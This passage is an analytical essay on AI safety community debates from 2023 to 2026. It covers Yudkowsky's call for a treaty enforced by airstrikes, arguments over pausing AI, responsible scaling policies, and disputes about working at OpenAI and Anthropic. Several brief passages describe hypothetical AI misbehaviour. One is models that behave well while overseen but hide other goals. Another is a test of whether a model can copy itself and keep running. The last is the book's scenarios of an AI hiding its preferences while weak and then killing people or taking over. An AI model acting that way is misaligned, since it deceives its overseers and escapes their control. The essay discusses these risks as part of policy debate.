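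Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article dated 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) expressed respect for everyone who had signed and called a six-month pause better than nothing. But he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that a fatal first mistake would leave nobody to learn from it.

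He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the biggest computer clusters, limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the limit as training methods improved. They would also track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train large models.

The passage on enforcement caused the dispute. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear powers, he wrote, should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from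 large training runs. He was describing what states should do under a multinational agreement that did not yet exist, and did not call for any strike at the time or for violence by private individuals. However, he clearly meant the threat to apply to countries that had never signed.

Press accounts were blunter. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky did rank the two catastrophes in that order, though accepting some risk of nuclear war to enforce a treaty is different from choosing the war. Futurism reported that Yudkowsky thought there should be "hell to pay" for anyone who broke the rules. Both outlets also quoted the airstrike sentence, so readers could check the summaries against it. Within days, a reporter raised the subject at a White House press briefing.

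Yudkowsky answered the charge of advocating violence in an addendum to the article on LessWrong. He argued that all laws, and any treaty that works, ultimately rest on force. He said he had been open about the force his proposal might require so that opponents could argue it was too much, and he thought it unfair to quote a call for law as a call for violence.

His allies were divided. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion under the article's full title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a defender called the proposal a treaty "with teeth". A critic replied that attacking countries that had not signed was no way to enforce a treaty, and that "teeth" was a euphemism for war. The defender's side compared the proposal to the ban on biological weapons, arguing that a country that refused to sign that ban and openly built such weapons might also face military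 action after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Someone else cited two airstrikes on foreign facilities that had not led to open war, including Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Unlike China, neither country hit was a nuclear power, as the same person admitted.

Much of the disagreement was about probabilities. One participant thought the plan reasonable for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the risk above 99 per cent, but "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20. Another answered that even a 15 per cent risk would make AI much more frightening than nuclear war. Both can be right, because the case for the plan depends on more than p(doom). If the threat of airstrikes lowers the probability of extinction by *r* and raises that of nuclear war by *w*, and a nuclear war would be a fraction *n* as bad as extinction, then the threat is worth making if *r* is greater than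 *w* × *n*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the threat removes a tenth of the risk from AI but adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war, which would be a tenth as bad as extinction. The added harm is then equivalent to 2 points of extinction risk. At a p(doom) of 99 per cent, the threat removes 9.9 points of risk and is worth making, but at 15 per cent it removes only 1.5 points and is not. If the threat adds only 10 points to the chance of war, the harm falls to 1 point and the threat is worth making in both cases. One participant asked the person who had cited 15 per cent to estimate the chance of war and the reduction in AI risk, which was more useful than asking whether 15 per cent is a lot.

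One commenter also raised an objection about Yudkowsky's confidence, arguing that someone who is nearly certain of doom, and knows that most experts are not, has reason to hesitate before taking drastic action on that belief. The commenter thought this objection applied less to writing an article than to taking such action, because the governments reading Yudkowsky would also hear from experts with more moderate views.

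### The EA Forum debate on a pause

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate on the forum about pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Companies would probably need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway, and the most careful ones would lose ground to the others. People had signed the letter as a compromise, in support of various stronger or cleverer proposals.

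| Proposal | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Companies stop training larger models at once | Too short to be useful, and progress jumps when it ends |
| Pause near the point of danger | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead over rivals lasts | Developers may not recognise the moment or know how big their lead is |
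| Pause until regulators are ready | Frontier training waits for an agency like the US drug regulator | A deceptive model might fool the agency |
| Indefinite stop | Governments ban frontier training worldwide | Some countries may refuse, and better chips and methods make the ban ever harder to enforce |

The most discussed contribution, Belrose's (2023) *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed all of these. It set out at length the objections she had given McLean in an interview. She argued that engineers make complex systems safe by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and that a pause would restrict safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought the community had already been through something similar before 2020, when it had no general-purpose AI to study and instead produced theory, most of which she considered useless or misleading.

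Belrose's most specific argument was about hardware. The computing power that a given sum could buy had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause ended suddenly, they could use all of it at once, and AI would leap ahead faster than anyone could test it. Belrose believed that nearly all the risk of catastrophe came from such leaps. During the pause, she expected illegal labs to appear inside the participating countries and the least cautious researchers to join labs based elsewhere, possibly working remotely.

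She was also more hopeful about alignment than most of her readers. Programmers can observe and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Training alters those connections directly, so in her view it would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan does nothing to improve the model's scores. Several readers objected that a model could learn to behave well while people had power over it and still have other goals, so good behaviour in tests would be no reassurance.

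One critic accused Belrose of attacking a "giant straw man". The critic wrote that she had assumed a temporary pause in a few countries, when advocates wanted a stopgap that would lead to international regulation. Two other essays in the debate had explained this, and she had been able to read them a week earlier. The answer in the thread was that a temporary pause and a stopgap sounded like the same thing. Belrose added a note to her essay saying that she would also oppose a successful global pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

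The critic had a point that nobody in the debate was defending the version of a pause that Belrose attacked most effectively. But more than 30,000 people had signed a letter calling for something close to it. Belrose also noted that neither the letter nor the proposal from PauseAI, founded in 2023, included a halt to hardware research. Her argument about a sudden leap depends on that research continuing.

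Another contributor, who thought the best alignment work happened inside the AI companies, proposed a conditional pause. Regulators would agree in advance on tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself to new machines and keep itself running. A developer whose model managed, say, 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability would have to stop until it could show the danger was under control. The contributor argued that researchers would get stronger models to study before the pause began. More people would also support the rule, on this view, because few object to not building something shown to be very dangerous, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The contributor admitted that a conditional rule is harder to explain, which is a serious drawback if campaigners get about five words of the public's attention.

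David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium leading to a treaty, replied that governments could not wait for the tests. Climate agreements had taken a decade or more to negotiate, and a pause that began only when a model failed one would begin years before any international rules were ready to replace it. The two positions were close, since Manheim had suggested a pause starting in two years and was willing to make it conditional, provided that diplomats started work at once.

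They differed more over campaigning. The advocate of a conditional pause expected public pressure to make companies do safety work that looked good instead of work that was good, and feared that safety teams would turn into public relations departments. Holly Elmore of PauseAI thought the community had neglected its best ally, the public. She argued that most people in Western countries already disliked AI and that campaigners in a democracy could use that. She was already leading protests at Meta's office in San Francisco.

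The participants gave more ground than one might expect from a community said to be at risk of a purity spiral. One supporter of a moratorium wrote afterwards that opponents had convinced him it would be harder to achieve than he had claimed, and that most of the disagreement was about what would happen, not about values. The advocate of a conditional pause became less suspicious of campaigners after Elmore acknowledged the hardware problem. The debate was by invitation and most participants knew each other's work, so it shows the community near its best.

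### Richard Ngo's two futures

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, was less worried about the policy than about the sort of people it would attract. In a comment on the debate, he described two futures for the AI safety community and said he was exaggerating both.

In one scenario, the community knows more about the most advanced AI than anybody else. Talented newcomers join because the conversation is good, as early programmers did in hacker circles, and people learn how models behave by using them constantly. When the public eventually demands regulation, there are plenty of competent and reasonable people to write it and carry it out.

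In the other, the community becomes like environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away many of the experts it needs. Someone had called a friend of Ngo's in machine learning "worse than Hitler", and he knew of people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like complicity. Members exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support, and come to think that anyone who isn't depressed can't be taking the problem seriously. Environmentalists had often blocked nuclear power, and Ngo feared that safety campaigners would similarly block some of the most valuable alignment research. The resulting regulations would be full of loopholes, because the movement would care more about making a statement than about details.

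Ngo wanted advocates of a pause to consider how their methods affected the community's culture, but he didn't ask anyone to stop advocating one. He wrote that groups trying to do good often pick a virtue associated with good results and display it more and more intensely until the two are no longer linked. This pattern is very close to a purity spiral, and he thought it had already happened with pessimism in AI safety and with optimism among accelerationists.

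One reader reversed the comparison between the two futures. A community of enthusiasts might make steady technical progress, but too slowly to prevent a disaster, while drawing more talent into the AI race. A movement like environmentalism might build broad coalitions, pass laws and move hundreds of billions of dollars into safer technology, as climate campaigners had done for clean energy. Ngo agreed that the campaigners had succeeded with clean energy but doubted that the same approach would work for alignment research, because it lacks clear measures of progress more than it lacks money.

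Others defended the people who would not pay for ChatGPT. One reader knew climate activists who gave up flying and rarely mentioned it, and said this made them more persuasive when somebody asked. Ngo replied that researchers who avoided the best AI would be like hackers who boycotted computers. The reader agreed about researchers but pointed out that few people are researchers. Ngo left out his employer at first, then added it within the hour when another commenter raised the conflict of interest. His stories are about real people, but there are too few to show that campaigning caused the behaviour or that it was common.

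### Responsible scaling policies and the charge of lying

Responsible scaling policies are the companies' own version of the conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop if its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. In autumn 2023, Leahy, the head of Conjecture, and his co-writer Gabe complained that people were using such policies to make a real halt look unreasonable. They said Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had used the idea to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted the policies, had called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe wrote that whenever they argued for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

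Leahy and Gabe were angry that much of the community did not disagree with them in private. Many people had told them that a saner world would stop, but said they would lose their own influence over smaller measures if they took that position publicly. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain. They argued that when people keep quiet because an opinion seems extreme, their silence is the reason it seems extreme.

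The first part of the complaint is plausible and hard to blame on anyone. Putting a compromise next to a bolder demand makes the compromise look more moderate and the demand more extreme. One commenter suggested that Leahy and Gabe were providing a useful radical flank, whose demands made milder regulation easier to accept. Their own complaint suggests that the companies had benefited most so far.

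The accusation of lying is weaker. One reader pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another asked whether most staff at the companies and their funders believed that all progress should stop. If they did not, the new standard would treat an honest difference of opinion as a hidden moral failing.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the US Senate. A senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that this was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then spoke of causing "significant harm to the world". Nothing he said was false, but a listener who knew only that answer would not have guessed that he had once written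 about extinction.

### How the predictions turned out

Nobody paused, so the predictions about what a pause would do remain untested. The companies trained models far stronger than GPT-4, and by late 2026 no government had signed a treaty like the one Yudkowsky proposed. A pause might still lead to the illegal labs and sudden leap that Belrose predicted. Safety researchers did get the stronger models she wanted them to have, but MIRI (2024) reported growing pessimism about whether anyone would solve alignment in time.

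Yudkowsky's political pessimism has held up badly. In "Death with Dignity" he predicted that nobody would listen, in the end, to the people who understood the danger. By 2024 MIRI no longer thought that talking to the public was useless. It made public communication and policy its top priority because international agreements to halt frontier AI had come to seem less hopeless than a technical solution. MIRI was no more optimistic about AI itself, and MIRI (2025) described the background to the change as trends in AI that pointed "increasingly" to disaster.

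Some critics of the TIME article expected it to alienate people and get everyone who worried about AI labelled a fearmonger. Others expected that if a few years passed without a catastrophe, people would ignore the next warning. Neither had happened by September 2026, when several AI chief executives called for a slowdown. A more accurate forecast from the same discussion was that so many prominent people would soon voice concern that Yudkowsky's reputation would no longer determine everyone else's. This doesn't prove that the article helped, because AI improved enormously in those years and people might have become just as worried without the article.

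The fear that the issue would split along party lines has also proved mostly wrong so far. In the discussion of *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a LessWrong post from late 2023, a commenter predicted that drawing attention to AI doom would mean "making it a partisan issue". Yet Republican and Democratic senators voted almost unanimously in 2025 against the moratorium on state AI laws. The vote shows that a cross-party alliance is possible, but it was about who may regulate AI, and senators had many reasons for it besides extinction risk, so the alliance might not survive a vote on a pause.

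The advocate of a conditional pause had predicted that willingness to stop would grow as models improved and the evidence of danger became easier to see. The chief executives' change of tone fits this prediction, though calling for a slowdown does not commit anyone to one. Ngo's warning is the hardest to judge, because the community still has both its technical researchers and its protesters. One of his readers guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to go wrong. If so, a movement that turned to public campaigning in 2023 would not show the damage before 2028.

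## The quarrel over taking jobs at AI companies

Long before the pause letter, people worried about AI were arguing about whether to join the companies building it. One of the first public quarrels began in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board.

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI was then a small non-profit. Open Philanthropy paid it $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined the board to oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, according to its *OpenAI General Support* (2017). It thought that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups doing only safety work. A friendly board member could encourage alignment research there and make the subject more respectable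 elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted a respected funder to endorse it as a safety project.

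The $30 million probably did matter to OpenAI. *Hot take*, a 2024 LessWrong post, dismissed it as "a paltry sum" for a startup, but a reader replied that OpenAI had spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. Its total spending that year was therefore about $32 million, and each year's instalment would have covered nearly a third of that.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone close to the grant put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without it at "effectively 0%". This person thought OpenAI would probably have created its for-profit company and looked for investors sooner. A critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. On those figures, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI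 could already afford 200 draws, its chance was about 87 per cent, and the grant would add only three or four percentage points. The person close to the grant rejected the comparison because they had seen investors fund another AI lab on the basis of much smaller milestones.

Open Philanthropy had planned to check whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. The same person said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but was unsure what could legally be made public. Outsiders therefore know very little about what the board seat achieved, although they know how much it cost.

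### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, promising to put safety first. Much of the community was delighted. Prominent members encouraged engineers to apply, and Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among the first investors. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for years, turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

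Tallinn later called criticism of his investment in Anthropic fair. He had hesitated at the time and discussed the question with Yudkowsky. But he argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors, and that he could spend his profits on safety.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Two of the directors involved, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to EA, and both lost their seats. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with him, left the company along with several of Leike's colleagues, and Leike went to Anthropic.

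These events are the best evidence against trying to make AI companies safer from the inside. People who shared the community's concerns had held board seats and senior research posts at OpenAI, and they still lost. But supporters of Anthropic could conclude instead that safety-minded people need a company whose leaders agree with them.

### The case for working inside

Holly Elmore, by then head of PauseAI US, rejected that lesson. In April 2025, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she told staff at the leading companies to quit. She allowed that joining had made some sense when the companies were small and newcomers could shape their culture, but thought it had become absurd to expect one effective altruist to influence a firm of a thousand people that had to satisfy investors and beat rivals.

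*Hot take* made the simplest argument against Elmore, questioning how anyone could test alignment ideas without the companies' models and computing power. She has answered that safety research which depends on a company's permission cannot hold that company to account. She also objects that training people for such research mostly supplies the companies with recruits, and has called EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She thinks useful technical work will come after a pause, under outside regulators. Her point about permission is a good argument for independent testing, but if no pause comes, her plan leaves very little time for research.

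Insiders also hope to change what companies do. One commenter listed reasons for taking such a job, including steering a company at a critical moment, influencing colleagues and warning governments. In another discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued that a large company is a collection of groups that may barely coordinate. An employee can learn which groups are open to persuasion, and a press office's caution is weak evidence about the engineers who choose training methods.

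Another commenter, Jason, suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true on average. This is a good reason for employees to be humble about their influence, though one who loses most arguments might still win an important one. Outsiders can also influence companies. *Hot take* predicted that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, would turn out to have had little or no effect on catastrophic risk. A reader replied, "I work at DeepMind and have been influenced by METR."

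Others argue that if everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, the people who worry least will build it instead, and progress may hardly slow. Jason asked Elmore whether the people who replaced departing effective altruists might make the companies worse. She answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, but that the movement outside them would become clearer and more effective.

That answer weakens part of her case. If the companies would carry on as before without these employees, most of them are not speeding up the race much, and the harm must come from what their jobs do to them and their friends. One reader asked why the companies pay so well for people who make no difference, and another suggested that such staff might help build profitable products while doing nothing for safety. But then the companies would lose something if they left.

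### Pay, loyalty and silence

Elmore's claim that insiders become corrupted has some support from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. When she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025 that EA had a "serious courage problem", he agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with it himself, especially while at OpenAI. He said that money, status and peer pressure have strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected". Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtime EA researcher, wrote that the idea that corruption is inevitable did not match his impression of the people he knew. Both men were describing personal experience, and nobody has compared people's views before and after they joined AI companies.

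As precautions, Jason suggested that people who take these jobs anyway live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave. One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 had similarly written down conditions for quitting, including a severe or wilful breach of the company's responsible scaling policy. A critic later asked why Anthropic's third version of the policy did not count. The critic argued that a promise to resign over a breach means little if the company can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome.

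Elmore thinks the greatest harm is that people stay silent. Some employees have signed confidentiality agreements, and people outside the companies hold back because they want to remain hireable or do not want to offend friends. The DeepMind researcher acknowledged that staff who make inflammatory remarks on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, but considered this normal for a large company. A critic replied that alignment researchers are a special case, because companies cite their work to justify carrying on. The critic thought researchers should challenge any rule that stops them from saying, when they discuss that work in public, that they wish the whole industry would stop, and should resign if the company refused to change it.

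Leaving for another institution may not make people more outspoken. Cotton-Barratt thought that people who want jobs in AI policy censor themselves more than people who deal with the companies. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who sympathised with Elmore, found policy professionals terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause.

### Two opposite complaints

A long essay on LessWrong argued that safety-minded researchers had themselves sped up the race, and called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Dario Amodei had helped lead work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and in 2020 he and other future founders of Anthropic published research on how models improve with more data, computing power and size. He, Christiano and others had also developed a method of training models on human ratings. They saw it as safety research, but it made language models much easier to sell.

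The essay answers three defences of this record. The first is that somebody else would have built such models anyway, but Google's executives had resisted spending heavily on them until ChatGPT appeared. The second is that a careful team could get ahead and use its lead to make AI safe, but OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a commercial product against Amodei's wishes. The third is the hardware argument, which Belrose later used against a pause, that building large models early prevents a sudden leap later. The writer objected that any reckless company could use the same excuse. He also accused Anthropic of competing on capabilities and lobbying to weaken a California safety bill, but conceded that it had been less reckless than OpenAI.

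The Anthropic employee with the written conditions replied that the essay was one-sided and many of its factual claims were wrong, but did not have time to explain in detail. Another reader thought the writer put far too much weight on slowing AI down. This reader argued that driving worried people out of the field would delay AI only slightly and leave the field to people who did not care.

Part of the argument was about what Anthropic had promised. A commenter recalled that Moskovitz believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees had told the commenter that this was only a strategic priority for a while. Either way, some early supporters seem to have thought the company would be more cautious than it turned out to be.

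Amodei's part in scaling up GPT is the essay's strongest evidence, because Google's reluctance suggests that others might have taken years longer to do it. But the writer skipped the details of Anthropic's safety research, saying it carried little or no weight. For readers who value that research, the essay leaves out half of the comparison.

*Hot take* makes the opposite complaint, that the movement is "way too sectarian" and keeps splitting in pursuit of purity. Its examples are Christiano's departure from OpenAI, the founding of Anthropic, the 2024 resignations, and a suggestion to blacklist whoever had approved the OpenAI grant. The writer thought each was an understandable response to danger but would do more harm than good, because people who leave give up money, computing power and influence. Prediction markets then suggested that human-level AI was eight years away, and the writer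 advised waiting until it was much closer before raising the alarm.

The post wrongly predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance because it could never match its rivals' computing power. Anthropic has become one of the leading developers, so people who split off do not always lose influence. Purity probably doesn't explain all these departures. The writer suggested that Leike and Sutskever might have left because they had lost an internal power struggle, in which case they had little influence left to give up.

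### Elmore's break with the insiders

Elmore had spent ten years in EA, first as an organiser at Harvard and later at Rethink Priorities, a research group. In 2016 she favoured getting safety-minded people into OpenAI. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when she thought employees could no longer restrain such a valuable product. In 2023 Open Philanthropy declined to support work on a pause. Elmore came to believe it had misled her about its reasons in order to protect Anthropic. Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic make the suspicion understandable, but she offered no direct evidence of that motive.

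By the end of 2025 she no longer considered herself part of EA. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations to PauseAI US, she predicted that the movement would split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry. She told readers that she was "already beating" them in argument and that they could not admit it. A reader called Tristan warned her that this would drive away undecided people, and she accused him of threatening to stop caring about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone else pointed out that Tristan had worked with a member of her team on a project supporting grassroots lobbying. One commenter, however, thought her tone attracted people who were tired of EA's politeness.

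In a later post, she announced that she was leaving the EA Forum for good. She wrote that she had been a hypocrite, because she had told others they could not change AI companies from within while she was trying to change EA from within. She said she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked at an AI lab, though she would help those who wanted to leave or to pass on damaging information. She also would not go to parties where she had to be nice to such people, or respect her readers' "compromised friends". One reader objected that he had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and felt that she was writing him off.

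Another reader answered her with figures from a 39-vote poll in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025). Only two respondents (5 per cent) wanted to speed AI up. Another 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 per cent wanted a pause now in some form, and 21 per cent wanted one after a particular event or threshold.

A different commenter pointed out that these figures did not answer Elmore, who was mainly condemning people who think the companies may kill everyone and still befriend or work for them. Denkenberger had also asked what individuals may do. Of the 27 people who voted on that question, 67 to 74 per cent accepted working at an AI company in some role. About half of those accepted work on making models more capable, and the rest accepted only safety work. The parallel *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* (2025) on LessWrong, with about 30 voters,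 found fairly strong agreement that safety jobs are acceptable, even at less careful companies. The most popular policy among its voters was an immediate global pause.

The samples were tiny and self-selected, but they suggest that many of the people Elmore was addressing agreed with her on policy and rejected her rule about jobs. Those two positions are consistent if safety staff do more good than harm, which she denies.

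### "Sellout"

The best-known clash between these views came in November 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy writing about AI risk, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Elmore responded "Sellout" on X and called his explanation "grade A cope".

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move at length and was unusually critical of his new employer. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe and that its benefits did not currently justify the risk. He thought a wiser world would not allow Anthropic or its rivals to try to build it.

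He gave several reasons for joining anyway. His philosophical background suited the work on Claude, and he wanted to see how a frontier company operated after years of writing about them from outside. He guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, because it could study dangerous behaviour in frontier models, share the evidence and support regulation. But he was wary of any hope that depended on Anthropic doing such things even if they severely damaged its business. He thought that even if Anthropic were harmful overall, some people there were right to stay because their own work did good.

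Carlsmith also answered the argument that Anthropic should stop because every company should. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing but all would be better off if everyone held back. Under some theories of rational choice, a player should follow the policy it wants similar players to follow. Carlsmith replied that some companies intend to keep racing whatever anyone else does, so their choices do not depend on Anthropic's.

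He acknowledged that several of his answers to other objections were incomplete. He worried that Anthropic was taking too much of the community's talent, and admitted that he was adding to the problem. His agreement with the company required approval only for public writing about his work there, but he expected informal pressure as well.

Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on money. One asked why someone helping to shape Claude would accept shares that could lose value if he advised against releasing a model. Another said that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. An Anthropic employee with shares claimed never to think about them when arguing for costly safety measures, and a reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now,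 partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and said he might give them up later.

Elmore explained her insult in a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that people congratulated him as if confessing his doubts had settled them. She also said he joined because it was the most exciting job he could get, and that he had let himself be weak.

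Elmore was right that candour does not make a choice good. But Carlsmith had given reasons both for and against going, and he can consistently think that everyone should stop and that some people should work on safety until they do. She was guessing at his motives. A better criticism is that he said little about what would show him to be wrong. He wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but his post did not say under what conditions. A reader who asked for them quoted Karnofsky's answer to a similar question. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky had said that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Liron Shapira, who interviewed Elmore, suggested that recruits should bargain for the right to say publicly that somebody ought to stop their employer.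 Carlsmith had come close to that by publishing his views before he started. He was still at Anthropic in 2026, working on Claude's constitution, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

### Signs of a purity spiral

Elmore's standards have become stricter. She once supported sending people into OpenAI, then told them to leave, and later stopped socialising with those who stayed. In the interview with Shapira, she also criticised him and Yudkowsky, who both want AI development to stop. But the companies have changed too. They are richer and more powerful than in 2016, their models are more dangerous, and Anthropic has loosened some of its commitments. Someone whose standards had not changed might also have turned against them, but that would not explain her criticism of allies who want a pause.

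Elmore's farewell post also condemned readers for the friends they kept, and she asked another forum member to join her in denouncing work with the companies, which is close to a loyalty test. However, there is little sign that many people have adopted her demands. She has also enforced limits for radicals on her own side, expelling PauseAI activists who wanted to break the law.

In a purity spiral, moderates leave or fall silent, but here the strictest person left. After her farewell post she wrote another, *You can just leave EA*, urging others to leave too. Kokotajlo and other critics of the companies describe pressure to keep quiet, so the pressure to conform may have mainly favoured moderation.

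Moderates also received greater rewards. Carlsmith's announcement scored 137 on the EA Forum, while Elmore's April post telling people to quit had a net score of 3 from 60 votes. Some of her other criticisms of the companies scored well, which suggests that readers objected more to her tone than to her opinions. *Hot take*, which attacked purism, had a negative score at one point. The financial difference was even larger. PauseAI US planned to spend $440,000 in a year, less than the reported pay of one mid-level engineer at Anthropic.

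Standing among campaigners on X may follow different rules, but nobody has measured it. Nobody has polled the same people repeatedly to see whether their standards are rising, or counted those who turned down jobs or lost friends over the issue. Testing the claim about corruption would require a record of what people believed before they joined a company, and a comparison with similar people who stayed outside. Carlsmith's November 2025 post is such a record for one person, and anyone can compare it with what he says after several years at Anthropic.

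## Plain speech or careful messaging, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book explains to general readers why they expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone. It was already on the New York Times bestseller list when Mounk, a political writer, interviewed Soares. Reviewers from within the AI risk community mostly agreed that the danger was serious, but argued over whether Yudkowsky and Soares had justified their certainty and whether such bluntness would help.

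### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train an AI rather than writing its goals by hand. Training can produce goals that nobody intended. Evolution favoured humans who spread their genes, yet people use contraception and join monasteries. In one of the book's invented examples, a chatbot called Mink is trained to keep people chatting. Once it is powerful enough, it kills them and talks to artificial partners that it finds more satisfying. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system would hide its preferences while it was weak.

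They propose largely what Yudkowsky proposed in his TIME article, a worldwide ban with military strikes as the last resort. They would also outlaw research that makes training cheaper and prohibit anyone from owning more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They expect the ban to last for decades.

Soares had already argued for speaking this way in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urged people, including those in AI policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often". He thinks listeners dismiss the worry if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as obvious and serious if the speaker does. He based this on his own conversations rather than an experiment.

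In *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI, while he was working on AI grants, why anyone should fund it when better-connected groups were available. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Most people in AI safety, he wrote, are unsure what to do. They put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 30 per cent, and they try to keep companies honest and help the responsible ones keep competing until the threat is easier to understand. He guessed that MIRI's figure was 95 to 99 per cent. He thought that MIRI and the majority both sincerely believed what they said, and that each also happened to think its own message was better publicity.

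Alexander recommended the book, though he calls himself a boring moderate. He had underestimated Yudkowsky before, when he doubted that Harry Potter fan fiction was a good use of Yudkowsky's time. The story later drew many talented students into AI safety. But he disliked the book's takeover scenario, in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerous after its makers discover a new way to make it smarter by adding chips. He felt the book had invented a technology to supply the sudden jump that moderates doubt. He also wished it had said less about policing a ban and more about how to get major countries to agree to one.

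The harshest review from inside the community was Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replied that this is true only if today's systems are too different to learn from, which she thought would require AI to leap suddenly from below human level to far above it. If progress is gradual, researchers get many attempts. The book mentions the leap in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. Collier did not think the need for publicity excused this, because the book's strict limits on chips follow from MIRI's version of the danger and not from milder ones. Yudkowsky told her that his argument did not depend on a sudden leap. *Contra Collier on IABIED* agreed with her that details matter, but preferred reviews like Alexander's, which disputed details while still addressing the larger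 question.

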